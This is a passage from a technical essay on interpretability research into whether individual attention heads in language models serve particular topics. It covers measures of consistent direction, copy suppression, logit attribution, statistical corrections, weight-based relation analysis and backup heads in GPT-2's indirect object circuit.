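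A value near 1 means that the head nearly always helps, and a value near 0 means that it nearly always harms. A value around 0.5 means that the head's effect has no consistent direction by this measure.

*Mean cosine similarity* compares the vectors themselves. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. After subtracting each vector's own average, because adding a constant to every logit changes no probability, one takes the mean over all pairs of prompts:

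$$C_h = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\bigl(v_h(x_i),\, v_h(x_j)\bigr)$$

Cosine similarity and sign agreement can disagree completely. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" on "The capital of France is" and 1 to the logit of "Rome" on "The capital of Italy is", and changes nothing else. The two vectors of logit changes are at right angles, and centring them makes their cosine $-1/(V-1)$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, which is about −0.00002 for GPT-2. The head therefore has no consistent direction by the cosine definition. But if the wrong answer on each prompt is the other capital, the head raises the margin between the right and wrong answers by 1 both times, so sign agreement is perfect.

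Two other invented heads show the reverse.

| Head | Adds on the France prompt | Adds on the Italy prompt | Cosine | Effect on the margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right capital | 1 to "Paris" | 1 to "Rome" | About 0 | +1 and +1 |
| Promotes capitals | 1 to both | 1 to both | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Always promotes "Paris" | 1 to "Paris" | 1 to "Paris" | 1 | +1 and −1 |

Only one of the three heads carries geographic knowledge, and it has the lowest cosine. A head that retrieves facts should have a low cosine, since each fact has a different answer. A high cosine would be more expected from a head that detects a topic and makes all of its vocabulary more likely. Sign agreement is the better definition of a consistent direction for deciding whether a head carries knowledge of a topic, because it follows the right answer from prompt to prompt. The cosine still helps identify what kind of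 head it is.

In practice, small changes to many irrelevant tokens can also dominate the cosine. If a head shifts 50,000 irrelevant tokens by 0.05 each, those shifts contribute 125 to the vector's squared length, while a change of 1 to the right answer contributes 1. Restricting the vectors to a list of plausible answers avoids this.

Neither definition involves a control topic. The comparison with controls comes from the topic contrast, the specificity $S_h$ from the basic procedure, which is the mean damage on topic prompts minus the mean damage on controls.

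A head can have a positive contrast even when its effect on the topic's prompts is inconsistent. Suppose replacing a head lowers the margin by 10 on one medical prompt and raises it by 0.5 on nine others. The mean damage is 0.55, and if the controls are unaffected, the contrast is also 0.55. But the head harms nine of the ten answers, so it is not a head for medicine in general, though it may store one fact.

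### A head with a rule but no fixed direction

Some heads have an effect that is easy to describe and still fail both tests of consistency. The best-studied example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that its main role across ordinary text is to stop the model from repeating itself, in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
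2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights are consistent with this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When the model is predicting a token, the head's attention scores are highest for that token in 95.7% of cases.

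The head applies the same rule on every prompt, but the direction of the change depends on which word the model was about to repeat. It suppresses "love" when the model was about to repeat "love", and "Adobe" in a passage about Adobe passwords. The cosine between such changes should be low for the same reason as with the two capitals.

Sign agreement also fails. Suppressing a repeated word helps when the repetition would have been a mistake but does harm when it would have been right. McDougall and colleagues found that the head was harmful on almost as many completions as it was useful on, although it lowers the model's loss on average. Most heads in the last three layers also had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions in a random sample of web text, and two were harmful on the majority while still being beneficial on average. A useful head may therefore have a sign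 agreement far below 1, and a researcher who required a value of 1 would discard most of the late heads in this model.

The choice of prompts can make the same head's effect consistently positive or negative. In the IOI task, the right answer is a name that appears earlier in the sentence and that the model already predicts. The head therefore lowers that name's score, and earlier studies classed it as a "negative" head. A topic test could mislead in the same way. The head would seem to suppress medical knowledge if the medical questions came with a passage containing the answer, and to supply it if they contained a plausible wrong answer. Control questions with the answers in the same places would expose both errors. The head also ranks first in GPT-2 small for suppressing continuations of repeated random tokens, which have no topic.

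The head does consistently spread out the output distribution, whereas most heads concentrate it. Deleting what it writes to the output is enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect may be a side effect rather than the head's purpose. Even so, a finding of "no consistent direction" applies only to the directions that were measured.

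The measure also affects how much of the head the rule explains. McDougall and colleagues kept only the copy-suppressing part of its output, replaced the rest with averages, and compared this with replacing everything. The rule accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect in KL divergence and 82% of its effect on average loss. But it accounted for only 45% of the absolute change in loss, where helpful and harmful changes cannot cancel out. (Copy suppression also produces some self-repair, because removing the source of a prediction leaves nothing to suppress.)

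### A fixed direction without any knowledge

A head can also pass a test of consistency for dull reasons. Two of them follow from the arithmetic of the model.

A head that only favors common words can pass all three tests without carrying any medical knowledge. Suppose it adds the same vector on every prompt, raising the logits of common words and lowering those of rare ones. Its cosine similarity across prompts is then close to 1. If the right answers in the medical set are more common words than the wrong ones, such as "heart" against "spleen", the head also raises the margin on every medical prompt. If the control set has no such imbalance, the head's topic contrast is positive too.

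The remedy is to use each word as both a right and a wrong answer. In the pair of prompts about France and Italy, "Paris" is right for the first and wrong for the second. A head that always adds 1 to "Paris" therefore scores +1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, so its average effect is zero. Comparing cosines within the topic with cosines between topic and control prompts also helps, because a general preference for common words would make both equally high.

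*Rescaling.* Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its own length. Replacing a head changes that length, and therefore changes logits that the head never wrote to. Suppose the replacement makes the vector longer by a ninth in directions that affect no logit. Every logit then shrinks to 0.9 of its former value (ignoring any constant that the model adds after the division), and so does every margin. The damage is a tenth of whatever the margin was:

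$$\delta_h(x) = 0.1 \times m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the original margin. If the model answers all the questions correctly, every margin is positive, every margin falls, and sign agreement is perfect. With an average margin of 6 on medicine and 2 on the controls, the damage is 0.6 and 0.2, and the head has a topic contrast of 0.4 only because the model was more confident about medicine. General disruption that makes the output more uniform would leave a similar trace.

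Researchers can check for this in three ways. They can match topic and control prompts by original margin as well as accuracy. They can plot damage against original margin, since pure rescaling gives a straight line through the origin. They can also hold the divisor at its value from the intact run, as McDougall and colleagues did in one experiment, so that only what the components write can change the answer.

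### Direct logit attribution and erasure

Fixing the divisor also makes it possible to calculate a head's contribution without replacing anything. The method is called direct logit attribution. Let $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ be the unembedding vectors of the two answers, $z^h(x)$ the head's output at the last token, and $\sigma(x)$ the divisor from the intact run. The head's direct contribution to the margin is

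$$\text{DLA}_h(x) = \frac{(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot z^h(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

These contributions add up to the whole margin once the MLPs, the token embeddings and any constants are included. One run gives a signed number for every head, so the method takes little compute and is useful as a first look. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applied it to 50 transformers trained to predict the rank of elliptic curves, a quantity from number theory, and found that the MLP in layer 1 contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head. This ratio compares averages of absolute values, so it reflects the sizes of the contributions but not their directions.

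Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect, which is what it writes straight to the logits. Replacing the head's output measures its total effect, including the changes this causes in later layers. The two effects can be similar, and most of the copy-suppressing head's effect on loss is direct. But most heads in the first nine layers of GPT-2 small have small direct effects. A head in layer 3 that marked text as medical for later heads to use could have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect.

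The opposite error is to give a large score to something that never reaches the output. A 2023 experiment found a case in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. One head in the first layer wrote a vector to the residual stream, and the vector was still there after the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then wrote roughly its negative, typically removing about 90% of it across 300 prompts. To check that these six heads were responding to the first-layer head, the experimenters subtracted that head's output from the information that the third layer's heads copy, without changing their attention patterns. This stopped most of the removal.

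Direct logit attribution counts the original vector but ignores its later removal. The experimenters picked four prompts where this would mislead. One was "I went to university at Michigan", after which the model's top prediction was "State", ahead of "University". The first-layer head received a sizeable score for this preference. Its score hardly changed when it was given unrelated text of the same length, whereas the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed severely. Since the first-layer head's output barely depends on the text, it can't be the source of the model's knowledge about Michigan State.

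In text from the model's training data, the erasing heads' scores had only a weak negative correlation with the first head's score (−0.16), probably because the erasing heads also have other functions. The correlation was −0.72 for the part of their output that came from the first head. This is one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can happen but not how common it is. It also shows that a consistent direction is weak evidence by itself, since later layers mostly erased this head's output despite its consistent direction. Replacing the head is a useful check because it removes both the head's vector and the later layers' response to it. A large direct score with little total effect suggests erasure or some other compensation downstream.

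### Searching a thousand heads

Even with a sound measure, a search over many heads will find some that score well by chance. For example, sign agreement might be measured on 100 independent prompts. A head with no real tendency is equally likely to raise or lower the margin on each prompt, so it has less than a 5% chance of lowering it on 59 or more. Among 1,000 such heads, around 44 would do so.

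The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 heads, 5% becomes 0.005%, and a head must lower the margin on 70 of the 100 prompts instead of 59. With only 20 prompts, it would need 19. The correction keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but misses heads with moderate effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by 1,000. Accepting every head up to that point keeps the expected share of false discoveries at about 5%, which is reasonable for a list of candidates that will be tested again.

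For the topic contrast, a permutation test is more suitable, because the outputs of different heads are correlated and the damage may be far from normally distributed:

1. Compute $S_h$ for every head and note the values.
2. Shuffle the labels "topic" and "control" among the prompts, recompute every $S_h$, and record the largest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Accept a head if its real $S_h$ exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

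The threshold accounts for the number of heads tested because it uses the best score across all heads from each shuffle. Five paraphrases of one medical fact have to be shuffled as a group because they are closer to one observation than to five.

Published work often uses looser rules. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. If effects were normally distributed, this rule would flag about 46 of every 1,000 heads regardless of what those heads did. A few very influential heads can also inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule misses the rest. In their IOI experiments, all the flagged heads belonged to the known circuit, but the rule missed others. With the margin as the measure, it found only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output.

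The highest score in a search is probably partly due to luck, so that head's effect will usually be smaller on new data. Testing on held-out prompts gives a fairer estimate. It also requires a smaller correction for multiple comparisons, because fewer heads are tested. With ten candidates and 100 new prompts, each head must lower the margin on at least 64 prompts, rather than the 70 required in the full search.

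Khan and colleagues made this test harder by also changing the kind of question. They ranked Laya's heads on questions about company departments and text topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. For comparison, they removed random sets of the same number of heads.

| Heads removed | Followed the name, top-ranked heads | Followed the name, random heads | Ordinary accuracy, top-ranked heads | Ordinary accuracy, random heads |
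|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |

The ranking carried over to new kinds of question, and removing the ten lowest-ranked heads had the opposite effect, raising the rate to 82.5%. These results are good evidence that the heads' directions were real. But the effect of removing ten heads was modest, and the 95% intervals around 66.9% and 75.0% overlap. Removing 40 heads had a large effect but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by more than 15 points, so the heads do more than read names.

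The random figures are averages of only five sets, which is too few to give strong evidence by rank alone. Even if the chosen heads beat all five, the p-value can be no lower than 1 in 6. Huang's 1,000 random draws allowed a p-value of about 1 in 1,000.

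## Evidence that some heads serve particular topics

Most of the evidence for topic-specific heads concerns narrow subjects such as countries, sports or months, where researchers can list the possible answers in advance. There is fairly good evidence that some heads retrieve or promote one kind of answer, but much weaker evidence that some serve a subject as broad as medicine.

### How attention retrieves a fact

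Geva and colleagues propose that in factual recall, early MLPs gather facts about a subject and attention then selects one of them. In one experiment, they used about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly and blocked the last token from attending to the subject's tokens, over several neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation (such as "is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to collect the relation first and then the information about the subject.

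The attention layers also depend on the facts that the MLPs add. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's vectors, from before the MLPs had finished adding these facts, those layers produced the right answer up to 50% less often. This is good evidence that attention retrieves facts, but it can't show that any head specialises in a topic, because each intervention affected every head in a layer and the prompts mixed many topics.

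Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at individual heads in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Their prompts had the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution, but split each head's contribution by the token it came from. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. If $i$ is the last token, $w_a$ the unembedding vector of the right answer and $\sigma$ the final divisor, the contribution that head $h$ draws from token $j$ is

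$$c_j^h = \frac{w_a \cdot \bigl(A_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j\bigr)}{\sigma}$$

Adding up $c_j^h$ over the subject's tokens, and separately over the relation's tokens, gives two numbers for each head. Chughtai and colleagues averaged these over many prompts with the same relation and sorted the heads by their ratio:

- A *subject head* draws more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. One such head extracts "basketball" from the names of basketball players but extracts no other sport. Another extracts several kinds of fact about countries, including their currencies and cities.
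- A *relation head* draws more than ten times as much from the relation. When the prompt asks for a country, it raises the logits of many countries, and the subject makes little difference to which ones.
- A *mixed head* falls in between and does both jobs.

Subject heads also act when the prompt doesn't call for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". The model gets the right answer because several contributions overlap on it, as in this example with invented numbers:

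| Added to the logit of | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads (facts about the Colosseum) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads (names of countries) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group of heads by itself can single out "Italy". The relation heads raise "Italy" and "Spain" equally, so their effect would not appear in the margin between those two, but it would appear in the margin between "Italy" and "Rome".

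Subject heads support the second of the four meanings of encoding a topic, that heads fetch facts which earlier layers have assembled, but they don't rule out that heads store facts themselves. A head whose weights turn a "plays basketball" signal in the subject's vector into the word "basketball" is reading a fact that an MLP put there, while a head whose weights turn "Jordan" itself into "basketball" stores the fact. Both heads would draw their contribution from the subject's tokens, and the weight tables of Geva and colleagues suggest that both kinds exist.

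Relation heads are harder to classify. They contain some knowledge, since they promote countries and not rivers, but not the location of the Colosseum. They come closest to detecting a topic, but they write candidate answers directly to the output. Chughtai and colleagues report that patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads ignore the subject. Preliminary results suggested that the claim is less true of larger models.

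The data set was small and handwritten, and the sorting applies to one relation at a time and measures only direct effects. One relation head was important for both sports and countries, so even a head with a clear function may not serve only one topic.

### Ranking heads by the words they write

*Head Pursuit* selects heads by their vocabulary. The method needs a list of words for the concept but no right answers. One experiment looked for country heads in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads:

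1. Run the model on training questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Record each head's output, averaged over the tokens of the question, so that every question gives one vector.
2. Collect the unembedding vectors of country names. A head that adds the vector for "France" to the residual stream raises the logit of "France".
3. For one head, find the country whose vector best matches the outputs across all questions.
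4. Find the mixture of the countries chosen so far that comes closest to each output, and subtract it.
5. Search for the country that best matches what remains. Repeat, typically for 50 rounds.
6. Compute how much of the variance in the head's outputs the chosen countries explain. Rank all heads by this share.

The matching step picks the word

$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_q \bigl| D_j \cdot R_q \bigr|$$

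where $D_j$ is the unembedding vector of word $j$ and $R_q$ is the part of the head's output on question $q$ that the earlier words have not explained. This procedure is a version of matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing for building a signal out of a few known pieces.

Searching the whole vocabulary instead of a list gives a description of the head. The top five words for one head in Mistral-7B were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The labels can be less precise than the words. For a head labelled "Politics", the top word was "COVID", followed by "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

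To test the selected heads, the experimenters multiplied their outputs by −1. Flipping eight of them, 0.8% of all heads, noticeably lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country. The score on other questions fell more gradually. Flipping random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. The experimenters also tried a simpler ranking, by the average logit that a head gives to country names. Flipping the heads it selected lowered both scores equally, so those heads matter for answering questions in general.

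The effects on image captions were larger. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes pictures, uses a version of Mistral-7B to produce its text. The table gives the number of words of each kind in its captions after the intervention and, in the last column, a standard score for caption quality. Both are shares of their original values.

| Kind of word | 8 selected heads flipped | 16 selected heads flipped | 16 random heads flipped (median) | Caption quality, 16 selected heads |
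|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Quantities | 0.84 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

"A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of eight selected heads by 5 had the opposite effect, raising the number of sentiment words to about four times the original and colour words to about one and a half times. In a test on toxic text, flipping 32 heads in Mistral-7B reduced the number of toxic replies to 0.66 times the original on one set of prompts and 0.49 times on another. The medians for random heads were 1.13 and 0.95.

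Flipping the sign of a head's output is a stronger intervention than ablating the head. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "France", replacing its output with zero lowers that logit by 2, but flipping the sign lowers it by 4. The model might do well without the head and still fail when the head lowers the logit of the right answer. These experiments therefore show that a few heads can control a kind of word, which is useful for editing a model, but they don't show that the model needs those heads.

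The country questions also test a type of answer more than a topic. "Which country hosted the 1998 World Cup?" would count as a country question in this experiment, even though it is about football. "Which river flows through Paris?" is about geography but would not count, because its answer is not a country. Similarly, when LLaVA-NeXT-7B classified images, heads selected for recognising digits also mattered for traffic signs, probably because many signs contain numbers. These heads seem to help produce number words wherever they are needed.

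The ranking can't distinguish a head that fetches the right country for each question from a head that promotes the same twenty countries on every question. Both could score highly, because country names explain the outputs of both. The ranking would also be hard to apply to medicine, which has no short list of answers. Words such as "heart" and "culture" are medical only in some texts, and *Head Pursuit* warns that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection.

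### Reading relations from a head's weights

Better evidence of storage comes from a method that selects heads without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, call it MAPS. Like the earlier analysis by Geva and colleagues, it turns a head's OV weights into a table with one entry for each pair of tokens:

$$M^h_{s,t} = w_t \cdot \bigl(W_O^h W_V^h\, e_s\bigr)$$

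Here $e_s$ is the vector for the source token $s$, and $w_t$ is the unembedding vector of the target token $t$. A large entry for "France" and "Paris" means that the head raises "Paris" when it attends to "France". For a relation $R$, such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva collected a set $D_R$ of correct pairs and computed the share of pairs for which the target is among the head's $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

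$$\phi_R(h) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\bigl[t \in \text{top}_k(M^h_s)\bigr]$$

For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 in models with a larger vocabulary. A head counted as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. Randomly generated matrices almost never reached this threshold. In five of the six models, none did for any of the 20 relations, and in GPT-2 XL five did, compared with 250 real heads. Some real heads scored far above the threshold. In Pythia 12B, the best head for capitals had the right city among its top ten for 97% of the countries.

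To check that the model uses these weights, Elhelo and Geva gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is" and replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with zero at the last token. They compared this with zeroing equally many random heads, and with the effect of zeroing the relation heads on other tasks. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads zeroed | Accuracy before | Relation heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed | Control tasks before | Control tasks, relation heads zeroed |
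|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 94 | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Object to category ("tiger" to "animal") | 75 | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| Copying a word | 150 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

For all ten relations tested in this model, zeroing the relation heads lowered accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, while zeroing random heads lowered it by at most 13%. Accuracy on the control tasks fell by up to 33%, but that largest drop was only from 3% to 2%.

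The results for capitals and languages are the clearest evidence so far that a group of heads can be both necessary for one kind of knowledge and largely confined to it. But the groups were large, with the experiment removing between 56 and 150 of Pythia 12B's 1,440 heads, and many of those heads barely had the relation in their weights. Only 31 heads met the 15% threshold for capitals, but the experiment zeroed 75 because it drew on every head with a score above zero. The test is therefore evidence about the group as a whole and doesn't show that each head in it matters. The experiment also didn't match the random heads by layer, although relation heads occur mostly in the middle and upper layers.

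The choice of control tasks also made specificity easier to find. A relation could serve as a control only if it shared less than 15% of the target relation's heads. This rule is reasonable for testing whether certain heads serve capitals, but not for testing whether they serve geography. If the heads for capitals also supplied facts about rivers and currencies, the rule would exclude the comparisons that a researcher looking for geography heads would need.

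The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1, a newer family of models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, zeroing only 19 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 89% to 22% and left the control tasks at 87%, an even more concentrated effect than in Pythia. But zeroing 54 heads for translation into Spanish raised accuracy from 94% to 97%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, zeroing 133 heads for the languages of countries lowered accuracy only from 96% to 90%. A head's weights can evidently contain a relation even when the model doesn't need that head to produce the answer.

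A table that links "France" to "Paris" is the most direct evidence among these studies that heads store knowledge. But in every model except the largest, Elhelo and Geva passed the source token through the model's first MLP before applying the head's weights. Some of the link between France and Paris may therefore come from that MLP, in which case the head would be retrieving part of what it appears to store.

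Most heads are not devoted to subject matter either. Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to describe the strongest patterns in the weights of over 2,000 heads. Among 107 heads with a reported pattern, 38% had patterns based on meaning, such as extending "day" to "month". The rest performed operations like capitalising a word or completing a fragment of one. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether a pattern was present.

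### Effects that differ between domains

A head may also work differently in different subjects without serving only one of them. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated earlier experiments on prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". They measured how much each head directly favoured the copied answer over the true one.

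Earlier work had described some of the heads that favour the true answer as factual recall heads. One of them is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied. Multiplying the attention from this head and one other to the false answer by 10 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But when Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, the same change made the model give the true answer less than 70% of the time, because the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is right.

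The replication then divided the prompts by the kind of answer, such as a location, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength between categories, but each kept favouring either the true answer or the copy. The answer's category made far more difference than the subject's, which fits *Head Pursuit*'s finding that heads specialise in the words they write.

The variation was much greater in Pythia-6.9B, where some heads had a strong effect in one category and almost none in another. Two heads favoured the true answer in some categories and the copied one in others. Their average effects over all prompts were 0.00 and 0.03, although the standard deviation across prompts was 0.78 for one of them. A search that began by discarding heads with little average effect would have discarded both, so it is better to measure each topic separately from the start.

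Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads specialise more as models grow, but comparing two models from different families can't establish this. They say that confirming it would require several sizes within one family. Their domain results also come from logit attribution, and they did not intervene on the heads separately for each domain. Because they assigned the categories to whole sentence patterns, each domain had its own wording, which is a milder form of the question-format problem. A head that responds to "The official language of" would look like a head for languages.

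Their reading of the weights gave mixed support. One head that favoured true answers about locations and languages had weights that promote words for those topics, but another that favoured true answers about organisations had weights that promote words for food, clothing and hobbies. Even where the words match the domain, the head may only be suppressing or copying words of that kind, which requires no factual knowledge. These results are better evidence that heads specialise in vocabulary than that they store or retrieve knowledge.

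### Components that many tasks share

Searching for the heads that serve a chosen concept can make specialisation seem more common than it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a comparison that starts from tasks instead, covering five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a difficult set of school science questions.

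For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated how much every head and MLP mattered and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples. In a typical example, 88.6% of the kept components belonged to the task's circuit under one method of estimating importance, and 78.4% under another. These percentages measure how consistently the same components were chosen, not whether their effects had the same direction. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing random components of the same types.

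The circuits were much less impressive on specificity. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ compares its own circuit with those of the other five tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with the first way of estimating importance and 5.4 points with the second.

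The gap compares the effects of removing different circuits on the same questions, whereas the specificity score $S_h$ compares the effects of removing one head on two sets of questions. A medical head could have a high specificity score but show no gap. For example, removing it might reduce performance by 40 points on medical questions and 5 on music questions, while removing a supposed music head also reduced performance on medical questions by 40 points. The medical head would then matter more for medicine than for music, but it would matter no more for medicine than the music head does.

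The finding is a serious warning about circuits but less so about heads, because a circuit here can include whole MLP blocks, which are large and which nearly every task is likely to need. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits by the first estimate, so the overlap between tasks is very weak evidence about attention. The components shared by all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were also mostly MLP blocks, and the few heads among them had general-purpose roles. That result does matter for heads, because it means a search by importance alone will find some that are useful for almost anything. Similarly, a knockout study of small models found heads for multiple-choice questions rather than heads for particular subjects.

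The six tasks also differ mainly in the skill they require. Only the two sets of science questions depend much on factual knowledge, and they share a subject and a format. Comparing questions on medicine, law and music in the same format would be a better test for topic-specific heads.

Any single ranking also calls for caution because the circuit changed more with the method of estimating importance than with the task. The two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared components. Circuits that the first method produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

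### Whether the head is the right unit

A model may have a topic-specific function even if no whole head is specific to the topic. Suppose one head supplies both capital cities and comparative adjectives. Removing it harms answers to both geography and grammar questions, so its measured specificity to geography may be zero if grammar questions are the control. If history questions are the control instead, the head may appear to serve only geography.

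Heads with several functions are common. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that Elhelo and Geva could classify implemented relations from more than one broad category, such as knowledge and grammar. The share was 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. The mixed heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe can also be divided into a part that reads the subject and a part that reads the relation, each with a different function. Ablating the whole head removes both parts.

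A single head can also be too small a unit to analyze. Elhelo and Geva found that many heads implement the same relation to different degrees, with no sharp line between heads that implement it and heads that don't. In Llama-3.1, groups of heads share some of their weights, and heads in the same group often implement the same or similar relations. Testing one of these heads separately may miss a function that the group carries out together.

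Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) splits ordinary heads into finer units in an attempt to find better ones. Some of these units attend to specific topics, which is evidence that models detect topics and that whole heads can mix a topic-specific function with others. But a unit that attends to medical words does not necessarily supply medical answers, so it would still have to pass the replacement test.

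*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its comparison using individual neurons inside the MLPs and found circuits that were far more specific to their tasks but much less consistent across examples. Zeroing a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task much more than zeroing another task's neurons. However, only about 4% of the neurons used for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with around 80% to 90% for whole heads and MLPs. Preliminary tests with features, which are patterns of activity that a separate algorithm extracts from the model, also did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

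This may be expected for a subject like medicine. If each fact has its own small set of units, two medical questions will share few units, and the shared ones will be those used to read the question, select an attribute or choose an option. Medical knowledge could then consist of many small parts, each specific to one fact, with no shared medical component.

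## Backup heads and why replacing an important head can change little

Removing a head can leave a model's answers almost unchanged even if that head contributed most to them, because other heads may take over. A researcher looking for medical heads could therefore rule out the most important one. The best-documented case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, which involves names rather than medicine. Researchers know which heads normally supply the answer in this task and which heads replace them.

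### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing answer is "John", the subject. Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the competing one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

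They explain this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

1. *Duplicate token heads*, helped by induction heads, detect at the second "John" that this name has already appeared.
2. *S-inhibition heads* carry that signal to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* attend from the last token to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

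The three name movers are heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's OV weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and one of these is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues later studied.

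Wang and colleagues found the name movers with *path patching*. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach the logits only by routes that avoid other attention heads, so no later head could respond to it. When they removed the name movers and let the rest of the model respond, other heads began copying the right name. They called these heads *backup name movers* and documented eight.

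### Removing the name movers

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover again. They used 96 prompts from a single template, repeated the experiment with four random samples of prompts, and replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros. Removing all three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29.

The direct contributions to the margin changed far more than the margin itself. In the table below, the row for everything else is what remains after subtracting the heads' contributions. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

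| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups tripled their contribution, but they account for only about half of the recovery. The other half came from heads outside the eight documented backups, which went from lowering the margin to raising it. Those heads include the two that suppress names, which had less to suppress once the name movers were gone.

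Removing different groups of heads shows how much the backups matter:

| Heads removed | Damage from each head alone, added up | Damage from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

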